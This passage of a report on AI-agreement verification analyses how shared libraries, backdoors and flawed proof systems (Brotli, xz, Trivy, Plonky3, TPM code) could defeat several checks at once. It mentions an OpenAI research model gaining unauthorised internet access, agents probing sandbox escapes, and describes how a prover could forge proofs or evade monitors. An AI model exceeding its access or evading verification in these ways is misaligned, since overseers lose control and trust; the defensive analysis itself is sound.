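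The fixes therefore arrived one product at a time. The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python* (2026) listed fixes available by 24 October for Bun (a rival of Node.js), two Python packages and the network programs Envoy and Istio. On the same day, *Broccoli2Shell* (2026), a website about the flaw, still listed unfixed copies in Microsoft's .NET runtime and in an extension for the language PHP. Microsoft fixed .NET on 25 October, according to FORSMILE's *【緊急】Node.js・Brotli CVE-2026-111497* (2026). PHP's developers replaced the copy in their Windows version a day later, according to Security NEXT's *Windows版「PHP」にアップデート* (2026).

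Some copies of the decoder were themselves copied into other software. Bazel, a tool for building software, has a public registry from which projects can take Brotli. OpenSourceMalware found on 24 October that all five versions in the registry had the flaw, and that a program published by the internet company Cloudflare was built from one of them. Bazel's team added a corrected version two days later. The five flawed versions are still in the registry, and a project that specifies one of them will keep using the faulty decoder until its developers change the version.

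According to *Broccoli2Shell*, several security scanners did not at first reliably flag the Python packages that contained copies of the flawed code, because the public record of the flaw named Google's project and not the packages. The affected programs on The Hacker News' list include cdxgen, a tool for producing bills of materials.

### A correction that nobody marked as a security fix

Google's developers had already corrected the fault in Brotli's public source code on 27 February 2026, with a note about detecting invalid data earlier, but they issued no new version or warning. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), nobody knew then that the fault was a security flaw. For almost eight months, anyone who read the change and understood its importance could have found the flaw, while users of the official releases still had it.

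A verifier therefore cannot assume that a flaw stays secret until it is announced. A patient prover could watch the public source code of every library in the verification equipment for fixes that the equipment's makers have not yet adopted. It would have the most time to exploit a flaw in products that contain old vendored copies of the library.

### Which copies were dangerous

A product with the faulty decoder was at risk only if it decoded data that an attacker could control. Envoy was exposed only if its operator had turned on Brotli decoding, and web servers that only compressed pages were safe. By 24 October, researchers at the security company Imperva had used the flaw to run their own code on one official build of Node.js, after several attempts, but nobody had demonstrated the same on the other products. An auditor who counted every copy as a failed product would overstate how often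 the flaw could defeat two products together.

Python programs could be exposed without using Brotli deliberately. Several popular Python libraries for fetching web pages automatically accept Brotli data when either of the two packages is installed. A harmless-looking addition to a device could therefore make the flaw reachable through code that was already there.

Most versions of the decoder in other programming languages were unaffected. *Broccoli2Shell* reports that the fault could not be triggered in the Java, JavaScript and C# versions, and that the Rust version caught the invalid data and returned an error. The Go version had the same logical mistake, but it could only cause a crash, because Go checks for writes beyond the end of a buffer and C does not. A crash may still matter to a verifier, since a crashed device cannot detect anything, but it is much easier to notice than a false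 reading.

Attackers soon tried to exploit the flaw. *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the security company ELLIO had recorded attempts by 26 October. The next day the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the bug to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. CISA gave federal agencies until 10 November to deal with it, and Singapore's agency issued a warning on 30 October, according to FORSMILE.

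According to Zorz, most of the major projects had released fixes by 27 October, but versions 20, 23 and 25 of Node.js will never get one because their developers no longer support them. For systems that cannot be updated, CERT-SE's *Kritisk sårbarhet i Google Brotli* (2026), an alert from the Swedish government's incident response team, recommends blocking access to Brotli, disabling it, or keeping the system away from untrusted networks. The last option would be hard to follow for a device that has to inspect the prover's network. A treaty device might have to stay in service for years, so its buyers would need to know who will maintain each copied library after the original vendor stops.

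### Finding flaws with AI

OpenAI discovered that the fault in Brotli was a security flaw while testing its own defences. The company had paused the training of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited internet access in September 2026. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters reports that the agents found several previously unknown flaws and that the Brotli flaw was discovered during this exercise. Training resumed on 1 October, and corrected versions of Brotli were released on 21 October, so OpenAI may have known of the flaw for three weeks or more before users could install a fix.

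OpenAI reported what it had found. Under an AI agreement, though, inspectors would be checking companies like OpenAI, which have some of the best tools for finding flaws. Searching for ways out of a restricted environment is also much like searching for ways around a verification device. Better AI will therefore raise g, the prover's chance of having found a flaw in the shared part, unless others find and fix the flaws first.

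The same tools can help the verifier. *Java library vulnerabilities* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in October that IBM and Red Hat had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries through a joint program called Lightwell. Pogorelec does not say how much of the searching AI did. Red Hat's Gunnar Hellekson presented the work as a response to AI agents, which can chain small weaknesses into a serious attack and "do not care if a codebase is ten years old".

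IBM and Red Hat have not named the libraries or said how severe the 400 flaws were, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include another Log4Shell or are mostly minor. The flaws do weaken the argument that a popular library is safe because its many users have already found its defects. But each fix improves the library, and searching one shared library for flaws benefits every product that contains it.

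Suppose AI tools cut the defect rate of every library to a fifth. Before the improvement, a shared part that is defective 0.25% of the time detects violations as well as two independent parts that are each defective 5% of the time. Afterwards, the shared part is defective 0.05% of the time, while the independent parts are each defective 1% of the time and fail together only 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. Detection improves in both arrangements, but sharing becomes five times as risky as using separate parts. The advantage of separate parts would shrink if the tools overlooked the same kinds of mistake in every library.

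Fixes also have to reach the equipment. "Finding a vulnerability is only the start," according to an IBM report quoted in *Open-source security rests on understanding risks, scaling fixes* (Geller, 2026). Lightwell's customers receive fixes adapted to the old library versions they still use, while everyone else waits for a public release. A customer could compare the old and new code and learn about a flaw that non-customers still have. If the prover subscribed to such a service and the makers of the verification equipment did not, the prover would have the same kind of head start that some companies had with Heartbleed.

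### Two checks with the same library

Suppose a verifier relies on a network tap from one company and a power-recording unit from another. Both devices send signed reports over an encrypted connection, and both contain the same library. If that library had a flaw, the kind of flaw would determine what the prover could do with it.

With Heartbleed, the prover could read the devices' memory but not change their measurements. If the memory contained the devices' signing keys, the prover could forge reports from both the tap and the power unit. Patching the flaw would not stop the forgery, because the stolen keys would still work until someone replaced them. The tap might also leak samples of the prover's own traffic to an outsider, so the prover would also have reason to want the flaw fixed. If the power unit used GnuTLS instead of OpenSSL, the prover could forge only the tap's reports, and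 the power readings could still reveal undeclared computing.

Log4Shell would let the prover take control of the software that keeps the records, and then alter or delete them. Small devices may not run Java, so the more likely target is the server software that gathers their reports. Both checks would fail together if that software logged text the prover could influence. The tap's software is more likely to log such text, because the tap handles the prover's traffic, than the software for a power unit that records only numbers. Both companies could be unaware that their products contained Log4j, and comparing the libraries they had chosen themselves would probably miss it.

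The Brotli flaw would defeat both checks only if both devices decoded data from the prover. A tap might decode such data to examine compressed traffic. A power unit that only compressed its own readings would be safe from the flaw, even if it used an identical copy of the library.

If both devices did decode such data, the two companies would probably patch their copies on different dates. Suppose one did so on 21 October and the other on 25 October, as Node.js and .NET did. If one working check is enough to catch a violation, the prover could evade detection only until 21 October. Secrets would remain at risk until 25 October, because either device could leak them. These dates assume that each update fully restores the device. If the prover had already planted its own code or copied a signing key, the verifier would have to reinstall the software from a trusted source and issue new keys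 before relying on either device again.

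## Tampering upstream of many products: the xz backdoor

The xz backdoor was deliberate, unlike Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the Brotli flaw. An attacker put it into a shared library in 2024, after spending more than two years gaining control of the project that published the library. The library is part of XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools that Lasse Collin maintained largely alone as an unpaid hobby. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages for the Linux distributions Debian and Ubuntu used XZ Utils. A Linux distribution is a complete operating system that its makers assemble from thousands of separately developed programs.

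### How a contributor became a maintainer

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the events from public emails and code changes. On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless change to the project's mailing list, and more useful changes followed. From April 2022 two other correspondents complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand the project to someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. The complainers' email addresses never appeared elsewhere on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks the complainers were probably fake identities created to pressure Collin.

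By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and by March 2023 was building official releases. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) found that most of Jia Tan's work was on documentation and translations, which earned trust and attracted little scrutiny. Only eight of Jia Tan's changes were malicious.

The attacker added the hidden code on 23 February 2024 and released it the next day in version 5.6.0. Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March, partly to stop errors the backdoor was causing in a debugging tool. Meanwhile, Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer to get the new version into that distribution, and an account with no other history asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1.

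### The route into OpenSSH

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to Linux machines remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use the xz library, but many distributions start their programs with the service manager systemd, which expects a message from each program once it is running. Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some others modified OpenSSH to send this message through systemd's library, which used the xz library to compress log files. On those systems, OpenSSH's login server loaded the xz library whenever it started.

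Code in a library can interfere with the program that loads it. The backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH used to check login keys, so anyone with a particular secret key could run commands on the machine without logging in.

The connection existed only in versions of OpenSSH that distributions had modified, so neither reading OpenSSH's own source nor tracing every transitive dependency of the published program would have revealed it. Tracing dependencies in the same way would have found Log4j in a Java program. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not modify OpenSSH in this way, so the backdoor could not reach their login servers through systemd.

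Suppose a network tap and a power-recording unit came from different companies, but both ran a Debian-based system with the backdoor and accepted remote logins. The holder of the key could have taken over both, even if neither device ever decoded data from the prover. Testing would probably not have revealed the backdoor, because a verifier without the key would have failed every time it tried to break in. A prover who plants a backdoor does not have to find an existing flaw, so g in the common-shock model would have to include the chance that the prover plants a backdoor and nobody notices.

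### Why source review failed

Open-source projects commonly publish their code both as a public repository, which records every change, and as a release archive, from which distributions build the software. The archive normally contains extra, automatically generated build files, so differences between the two do not look suspicious.

The attacker altered one of these extra files, which appeared only in the archive. During the build, the altered file extracted the rest of the backdoor from what looked like test data in the repository. A compression library needs such data, including deliberately damaged files, to check how it handles bad input. According to Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024), the project's notes had long said that many of its test files were made by hand and had no better source than the files themselves. Reviewers therefore had nothing to compare the new ones with.

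The build file added the backdoor only when someone built a package in Debian's or Red Hat's format on a common type of processor. An investigator who compiled the library without building a package would have got a clean copy.

Digital signatures would not have helped, because Jia Tan was a genuine maintainer. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests requiring two of three people to sign each release, though it did not test this on a reconstruction of the xz attack. Under that rule, the attacker would have had to deceive a second signer or invent one. Either seems possible, since Collin had accepted a preparatory change in 2023 from another account with almost no history.

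### A near miss

Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a Debian development system were using a lot of CPU time. He reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) that a refused login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.299 seconds without it. He might never have investigated if the backdoor had run faster. He warned Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March 2024, 33 days after the release of xz 5.6.0, and told the public the next day.

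The compromised versions had mostly reached systems meant for testing. Bonaccorso (2024) reported in *xz-utils security update* that Debian had them in its testing, unstable and experimental versions, but knew of no affected stable version. Red Hat (2024) found them in Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta, but in no version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, its commercial product. Red Hat also believed that the malicious code had not taken effect in the Fedora 40 builds.

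Przymus and Durieux call the case a near miss and know of no use of the backdoor against anyone. The figure of nearly 30,000 packages measures how widely distributions used xz, not how many machines an attacker entered.

### Tracing the product as installed

An auditor could have found the connection by examining OpenSSH as a distribution had built and installed it. A Linux program normally lists the libraries it needs at startup, and each library lists the others it needs. Following these lists would have led from OpenSSH to systemd's library and then to xz.

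These lists have since become less complete. On 29 February 2024, five days after the release of version 5.6.0, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading the xz library automatically. The proposal was part of a wider effort to reduce dependencies, and the project accepted it on 5 March, before anyone had found the backdoor. The change would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it, and Cox mentions speculation that the attacker hurried for this reason.

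The change reached users in June 2024 with systemd 256, which loads xz and two other compression libraries only when it needs them, according to the release notes quoted in *systemd 256 released* (Jernberg, 2024). Linuxiac's *Systemd 259 Released With Major Changes Ahead of Legacy SysV Removal* reports that a later version does the same with several more libraries, including one for authenticating users. OpenSSH's developers also wrote their own code for the startup message, so that distributions would no longer need systemd's library for it.

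Loading libraries on demand reduces exposure but hides dependencies. On Fedora's mailing list, one participant acknowledged that this approach would have stopped the xz backdoor, but objected that it made things "even less transparent". Poettering (2024), a systemd developer, accepted the point and proposed that programs carry a machine-readable note of their optional libraries. Systemd's own programs have carried such notes since version 256. Auditors need tools that can read these notes, and other software that loads libraries on demand may not have them.

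### Comparing releases with their source

Comparing the xz archive with the repository would have exposed the altered build file, but only if the auditor had examined every difference, and nearly all of them were harmless. A simpler defence is to build from the repository, which did not contain the file that activated the backdoor. Arch Linux switched to this on the day of Freund's private warning. Reproducible builds would have helped only if they started from the repository, because everyone who built the archive the same way could have got the same backdoored library.

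Neither method would have caught everything. On 28 February 2024 Jia Tan added a change with a small typing error that made the build process's check for Landlock, a Linux security feature, always fail. The xz program was then built without that protection. Anyone could read the change in the repository, but the error was easy to overlook.

### Recording who controls each project

Two devices with no libraries in common can still depend on the same person, if that person can publish new versions of a library in each. A bill of materials that lists only components will not show this dependency. Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). In March 2024 Collin also proposed listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel, the core of every Linux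 system.

Control of xz passed to the attacker in stages. Jia Tan set up the project's new home on the code-hosting site GitHub in December 2022, and so owned it. In March 2023 Jia Tan arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing service, and in January 2024 took over the website. An auditor's record should therefore cover each of these powers and the dates on which they changed hands:

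- changing the code
- building and signing releases
- receiving bug reports
- running the website

*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government meeting on software supply chains wanted to know who develops and provides their software, whether open-source or proprietary. The name Jia Tan alone would have told them little, because no such person appears to have existed outside the attack.

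Such records will also raise many false alarms. Przymus and Durieux found it hard to distinguish the attacker's behaviour from that of an enthusiastic volunteer. After the attack, a long-standing contributor became xz's second maintainer, which would have looked like another transfer of control. When a maintainer changes, an auditor could examine the next few releases closely rather than reject the product.

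Przymus and Durieux think xz was attractive to attackers partly because it had a single developer and a small community. Because attackers choose their targets, a device with fifty well-run dependencies and one that is neglected may be only as safe as the neglected one. An auditor with limited time should probably start with projects that depend on one or two people.

### The Trivy scanner

Products that share no code can still depend on the same tools to build or inspect them. Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security, searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many organisations run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their software, often giving it access to passwords and signing keys.

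Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers took over the scanner Trivy. In late February 2026 they stole an access token from the project's automated build system. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, which the attackers used on 19 March to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a component that runs Trivy on GitHub, so that organisations requesting an old, trusted version received malicious code instead. The code stole passwords and keys while the scan produced the expected results.

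Aqua contained this attack within about three hours, although users could still download some of the altered code until the next morning. The attackers then regained access and published two more malicious versions on 22 March. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that customers who had downloaded Trivy from its service between 19 and 23 March might have had their credentials stolen.

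One victim was the European Commission, which had received the malicious version of Trivy through normal updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, has high confidence that the attackers used Trivy to obtain a key to the Commission's cloud accounts. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a web hosting service. The data related to the websites of up to 71 of the service's clients, including at least 29 other EU bodies. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the security company Mandiant counted more than 1,000 affected cloud software environments in the wider campaign, which also involved other tools.

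If the makers of the tap and the power unit had both used Trivy, the attackers could have stolen both companies' firmware-signing keys. Neither device would have contained Trivy, so an auditor comparing their bills of materials would have found no overlap. The auditor would need to ask each maker which tools can access its source code and keys.

The auditor's scanner is also a shared dependency. The attackers did not falsify Trivy's results, but a scanner with falsified results could hide the same component in every product it examined. Using two scanners from different developers would make hiding a component harder. Running them on a machine without network access or signing keys would limit what a compromised scanner could steal.

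CERT-EU advises organisations to identify the GitHub components they use by a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact code, because attackers can redirect a version label to different code. Aqua's commercial edition of Trivy escaped the attack because the company builds it on a separate system and adopts changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

Delay also protected most Linux users from the xz backdoor, since stable distributions are slow to adopt new versions. But delaying updates conflicts with the need to install fixes quickly. Attacks on the Brotli flaw began within five days of the fix. A verifier with two layers could update one device immediately and the other several weeks later. A malicious release would then usually reach only the first device, and a flaw with a published fix would remain only in the second. In either case, the unaffected device could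 still detect a violation, though the affected one could leak secrets. The delay also helps only if someone discovers the tampering before the second device updates, which for xz would have required a delay of almost five weeks.

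## Reference code and published designs copied by separate teams

Two products can also inherit the same mistake because their makers worked from the same published design. Both products may run identical code, each vendor may have adapted sample code that came with a standard, or the teams may have written all their own code from the same paper, which was wrong or unclear. An auditor who compares lists of components should find identical code, may miss adapted code, and will not find a shared paper.

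Such mistakes have already turned up in cryptographic proofs of computation and in the security chips that sign attestations, both of which AI verification may rely on.

### How a proof checker asks its questions

In a cryptographic proof, the proof generator first commits to certain values. The proof checker then picks a random number that the generator could not have predicted, and the generator must respond to it. A generator that did the computation can respond correctly to any number, but one that did not has to guess, and in a secure system its chance of success is about 1 in 2¹²⁸, according to Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK*.

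Suppose the generator claims that two numbers, a and b, are both zero. To save work, the checker picks a random number r and tests both at once by checking that a + r × b = 0. If the generator must fix a and b before it receives r, a false claim passes for at most one value of r. If it receives r first, it can choose b to cancel any a. If the checker leaves out r and tests only a + b = 0, the values 5 and −5 pass.

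A live exchange of questions and answers is inconvenient, and nobody else can check the result later. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces it with a proof that fits in a file anyone can check. The generator feeds the conversation so far into a hash function, which turns any data into a short, unpredictable number, and uses that number as the question. The checker repeats the calculation to confirm the number.

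The method is safe only if everything the proof depends on goes into the hash. If b is left out, changing b does not change r, so the generator can compute r first and then choose b. Trail of Bits's rule of thumb is that the hash must include every public value in the statement being proved and every public value computed in the proof. Honest proofs still pass when a value is missing, so ordinary tests will not reveal the mistake.

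### One library in two zkVMs

Plonky3 is a free library of building blocks for such proofs. Two competing zkVMs use it: SP1, from the company Succinct, and OpenVM, which the company Axiom helps to develop.

Guibas's *SP1 Security Update* describes three flaws that Succinct fixed in early 2025. One came from Plonky3, which combined several claims into a single test, roughly of the form a + r × b, but left the claims out of the hash that produced r. SP1 has two proof checkers. The direct checker is an ordinary program, and the recursive checker is written so that its own run can be proved, which lets SP1 merge many long proofs into a short one. The direct checker called Plonky3, and the recursive checker used logic "ported over" from it, so both had the flaw.

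Plonky3's developers found two more flaws that spring, both in a test called FRI. A proof encodes a program's run as polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + x + 5. A polynomial's degree is its highest power of x. Checking a polynomial at a few random points is reliable only if its degree is low, because two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points. FRI tests the degree by repeatedly folding the polynomial into a smaller one, using a new random number each time, until the result is small enough to send in full. Along the way, it adds in other polynomials that started out smaller.

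According to OpenVM's advisory, Plonky3's direct checker did not check the degree of the final polynomial, so a generator could get one accepted even if its degree was too high. The checker also added the smaller polynomials without multiplying them by a random number, so their high-degree parts could cancel out, like 5 and −5 in the example.

OpenVM's recursive checker was written separately, but this prevented only the flaw in the final degree check, where its design differed from Plonky3's. OpenVM's checker required the final polynomial to be a constant, a single number with no powers of x, which ruled out a higher degree. Its developers had followed Plonky3's method for adding in the smaller polynomials, so both checkers had the flaw in that step.

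The table adds the other two flaws that Guibas describes and one from April 2026, which OSV's *GHSA-63x8-x938-vx33* (2026) records.

| Flaw | Where it came from | Direct checker | Recursive checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP1: claims left out of the hash | Plonky3 | Affected | Affected |
| SP1: order of the proof's tables not checked | SP1 | Affected | Not affected |
| SP1: partial run could pass as complete | SP1 | Not affected | Affected |
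| OpenVM: final degree not checked | Plonky3 | Affected | Not affected |
| OpenVM: random factor missing | Plonky3 | Affected | Affected |
| SP1: number of table rows not fixed (2026) | SP1 | Not affected | Affected |

Each flaw that originated in SP1 affected only one checker, while two of the three from Plonky3 affected both. Six flaws are too few to establish a pattern, but a verifier who ran both checkers would have been exposed to only those two. For this, the prover would have to provide the original long proofs as well as the short one, because the direct checker needs them.

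Audits did not prevent these problems. In July 2024, Least Authority's *Plonky3 Security Audit Report* (2024) reported the finding "Fiat-Shamir in FRI Is Incomplete", about six months before SP1's developers fixed an error of the same general type. Two firms had audited the code that failed to check the order of the tables, according to GitLab's *GHSA-c873-wfhp-wx5m* (2025), a copy of SP1's formal advisory. Succinct found that flaw itself while preparing a new version.

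### Who was exposed through Plonky3

The customers of both zkVMs inherited the flaws found in spring 2025. Scroll, a blockchain network that uses OpenVM, received a warning on 3 May and installed the fix on 26 May, according to the Scroll Security Council. L2BEAT, which tracks the risks of such networks, dates SP1's corrected release to 3 June. It also lists a separate Plonky3 flaw that SP1's developers had fixed in March, so SP1 needed three repairs in about six months for errors in this one library. Toufeeq's *Transparency Report 18* describes an emergency upgrade at Avail, another network, which depended on Plonky3 only through SP1.

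The Scroll Security Council judged that nobody could meaningfully have exploited the flaw on its network, because outsiders could not produce proofs there. An AI agreement would lack this protection, since the party under suspicion would produce the proofs. The council also plans a system that relies on several kinds of proof. But if Scroll had already paired OpenVM with SP1 that May, both would have had flaws from the same library.

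RISC Zero, another zkVM, might have been a better choice to pair with SP1. L2BEAT lists three RISC Zero flaws for 2025, including a mistake in dividing signed numbers, and attributes none of them to Plonky3. A prover trying to cheat a verifier who required proofs from both zkVMs would probably have needed to know of a flaw in each at the same time.

Another Plonky3 flaw, CVE-2026-46654, became public on 21 May 2026. It was in the code that computes the Fiat–Shamir questions. That code has to produce different questions for different conversations. vuln.today's *Plonky3 CVE-2026-46654* (2026) lists three ways the code could ignore part of the data and so produce the same questions for two different conversations.

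The faulty library had reached OpenVM and, through it, Scroll. Scroll's *Announcement* lists the fix among the reasons for an upgrade of its main network planned for 25 June, five weeks after the disclosure. It does not specify whether OpenVM used the faulty function, and a product that contained the library but did not use that function would have been safe. Succinct does not appear to have published a notice about this flaw for SP1, so the flaw has not been shown to have defeated two rival zkVMs.

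A project can replace its proof system and still depend on the same library. zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026) examined SWIRL, the largely new proof system design in OpenVM 2.0. During the audit, OpenVM's developers still had to update the Plonky3 library to a later release.

### Security chips built from a standard's own code

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores a computer's keys and can sign attestations about the software the computer started. Some TPMs are separate chips, and others are programs that imitate the chip for virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. An industry body, the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), publishes the TPM 2.0 standard together with reference code, which vendors adapt for their own products.

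Two memory flaws in the code, found by the security company Quarkslab, became public in 2023. CVE-2023-1017 let a command write outside the memory set aside for it, and CVE-2023-1018 let a command read outside that memory. An attacker could use them to read sensitive data or overwrite protected data such as cryptographic keys, according to *TCG TPM2.0 implementations vulnerable to memory corruption*, a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws.

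Quarkslab's *Vulnerabilities in the TPM 2.0 reference implementation code* reports that the flaws affected every virtualization product its researchers tested, as well as hardware TPMs. The researchers had not expected the flaws to be so widespread. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *TPM 2.0 Library Vulnerabilities May Affect Billions of IoT Devices*, TCG warned that further analysis might identify "additional instances".

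A third flaw in the reference code, CVE-2025-2884, followed in June 2025. A function that signs data did not check that the requested signature method suited the key, so it could read beyond its own memory. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-2884 (GCVE-0-2025-2884)* (2025) lists the SIMATIC CN 4100, an industrial network device from Siemens, as affected. The record at GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, links to an advisory from Intel. Microsoft released its Windows fixes on 14 October, four months after the disclosure, according to Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2025).

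Adapted code is harder to trace than an identical library because each adapted version may have its own name. For example, libtpms, an open-source TPM program, has a separate number, CVE-2025-49133, for its version of the 2025 flaw. Debian's *CVE-2025-2884* marks the original number as irrelevant to Debian's packages and refers readers to the libtpms number. An auditor who searched only for the original number could conclude that a device containing libtpms was unaffected.

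The same flaw can also have different effects in different products that copied it. CERT/CC notes that the impact of the 2025 flaw depends on the vendor's implementation, and that an attacker might obtain secret data or only stop the TPM from working. Suppose that an AI server and a network tap have TPMs from two vendors who both used the reference code. The flaw might leak the server's attestation key, which would let the prover sign false statements about its software, but only crash the tap's TPM. The verifier would notice the crash and could still inspect the tap.

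An attacker needs local access to a TPM to exploit any of these flaws. This requirement helps protect an office computer from outsiders, but a verifier has to guard against the prover, who operates the machines and has local access from the start.

TCG corrected the code and the standard after the 2025 disclosure, which gave vendors a common fix. CERT/CC urges vendors to use the latest version.

### Mistakes that teams took from a paper

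In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that seven projects had insecurely implemented the Fiat–Shamir transform, which is central to most zero-knowledge proof systems. It called the flaw Frozen Heart. The projects came from separate organisations, including ING Bank and the blockchain company ConsenSys, and covered three proof designs. In each project, the hash left out values it should have included, so a prover could forge proofs.

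For one of the designs, Bulletproofs, the mistake was in the original academic paper, which recommended an insecure way of computing the hash. A team that followed the paper would have produced a faulty program, and comparing the two would not have revealed the mistake because both contained it.

With PlonK, another of the designs, the problem was how teams read the paper. The paper's instructions are to hash the "transcript", but teams at ConsenSys, Dusk Network and Iden3 all left out the public inputs, the values that both the generator and the checker can see. Trail of Bits at first blamed the paper for never explicitly defining the word, but its updated post, *The Frozen Heart vulnerability in PlonK*, acknowledges that the paper explains the term earlier in the text and is not flawed. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment similarly made common errors because they struggled with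 the same difficult parts of one specification.

The PlonK paper went through several revisions, and Trail of Bits found that many implementations did not follow the latest one. Iden3's program appeared to follow a version from about March 2020. An auditor could therefore record a paper and its date as a dependency, as with a library and its version number.

Corrections to a paper spread slowly because they don't reach existing programs through software updates. Trail of Bits notified the seven projects on 18 March 2022. By 12 April, four had fixed their programs and ING Bank had deleted its own, but Trail of Bits could not reach the other two. The Bulletproofs paper was corrected, which would help new readers but not alert anyone who had already written a program from the old text.

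A study summarised by zkSecurity analysed 141 actual vulnerabilities in implementations of SNARKs, a family of short proofs that includes PlonK. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports Fiat–Shamir errors related to Frozen Heart in six zkVMs, and attributes them partly to papers that describe only the interactive version of a proof, in which the generator and checker exchange messages.

Separate teams can make similar errors independently. In 2026 the developers of Triton VM, another zkVM, corrected a mistake in how its checker chose random numbers for FRI, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Triton-Vm package*. The mistake resembles the Plonky3 flaws, but the two teams may just have made errors at the same difficult step. For a verifier, the cause matters less than whether one false proof, or one method of forging proofs, would work against both products.

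### How much separate teams help

A flaw in a shared text is less dangerous than one in shared code, because some teams working from the text still write correct implementations. Trail of Bits also found a good number of these, mostly by groups whose code had been through internal and often external audits.

Suppose a paper has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake, and each team working from a faulty paper has a 60% chance of repeating the mistake. Any one product then has the flaw 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.6). If three teams write separate programs from the paper, all three have the flaw about 1.1% of the time (0.05 × 0.6³). If three products contain the same code, with the same 3% chance of a flaw, all three have it 3% of the time. If their flaws are unrelated, all three are faulty only 0.0027% of the time (0.03³).

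These percentages are invented, but the differences between the cases do not depend on the exact figures. Each additional team has some chance of avoiding the paper's mistake, whereas another copy of the same code has none. Adding teams would help less if they consulted each other or learned from the same tutorial.

Published test vectors, which are sets of inputs with the correct results, could reduce the risk further. Trail of Bits suggests them because a program that computes the hash wrongly would fail them, but it thought it unlikely that anyone would produce them for every proof design. The vectors would also have to come from a correct program, or every team whose program matched them would have the same error.

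AI may help find mistakes before teams copy them. According to zkSecurity, Google Research used its Gemini model to find a bug in a cryptography paper. A prover could search papers the same way, and an error would be especially useful to it because the error would suggest where to look for flaws in every product based on that paper.

Some developers now use software to check their code against a formal specification. According to Scroll, OpenVM's developers have done this for the zkVM's basic instructions, using the proof language Lean. This can rule out many programming errors, but a program can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification is wrong. When zkSecurity audited OpenVM 2.0, it therefore also reviewed the mathematical argument that SWIRL is secure.

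### Forged proofs about AI models

For detecting violations, the proof checker matters more than the proof generator. A prover that wants to cheat can write its own generator, so a correct generator doesn't protect the verifier against false proofs. Two products with different generators but the same checker therefore provide only one independent check. The official generator still matters for secrecy, because it handles the model's weights.

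The public values in a proof about an AI model might include the test question, the model's answer and a fingerprint of the weights. If the hash leaves some of them out, the prover may be able to make a false proof that the verifier accepts, attributing an answer to the declared model that it never gave. A developer might then appear to pass a safety test that its model would fail.

A verifier can limit the damage by controlling some of the proof's public values. According to Trail of Bits, a prover can exploit the PlonK flaw only if the checker accepts public values that the prover chose. The verifier could write the test questions itself and require a fingerprint that the prover committed to earlier. But the prover must still supply the model's answer, because the verifier doesn't know it in advance.

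Forged values may also look wrong. In the simplest forgery that Trail of Bits describes, the values are essentially random, so a forged answer in ordinary language would probably be gibberish. But Trail of Bits warns that a more sophisticated attacker could choose values to its advantage.

Proofs of training may be more exposed to forgery. The result of a training step can be a fingerprint of the new weights, and because genuine fingerprints also look random, the verifier could not recognise a forged one by its appearance. But the verifier could require later proofs to start from the same fingerprint, and the prover would have to forge all of those too.

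A developer who runs an AI model inside a zkVM depends on everything the zkVM is built from. SP1 and OpenVM, for example, both use Plonky3. OpenVM 2.0 also uses another library, Halo2, to compress its final result into a short PlonK proof. A verifier who wanted a second, independent proof of the same computation would have to compare the libraries and papers behind every stage, because a flaw in the checker for any one stage could let a false result through.

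## Licensed circuits and firmware inside different vendors' hardware

Shared parts are harder to find in a chip than in a program, because the chip's packaging hides its licensed circuits, firmware and signing keys. Flaws in such parts have reached products from many vendors at once, and some lasted more than a decade.

### How a chip is put together

Engineers describe a chip in a hardware description language. The text looks like a computer program, but it specifies circuits that all work at the same time, not instructions that run in order. A few lines might specify that the main processor stays off until another circuit has checked the first program the processor will run. The company that sells the chip usually writes only some of this code and gets the rest from IP cores.

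Software tools then translate the code into logic gates, tiny circuits that each do one simple job, such as checking whether two inputs are both on. Other tools place the gates and route the wires between them. This produces the layout, a set of precise drawings for each layer of the chip. A foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, makes the chip from the layout. Later, the chip company or its customers load firmware and secret keys onto it.

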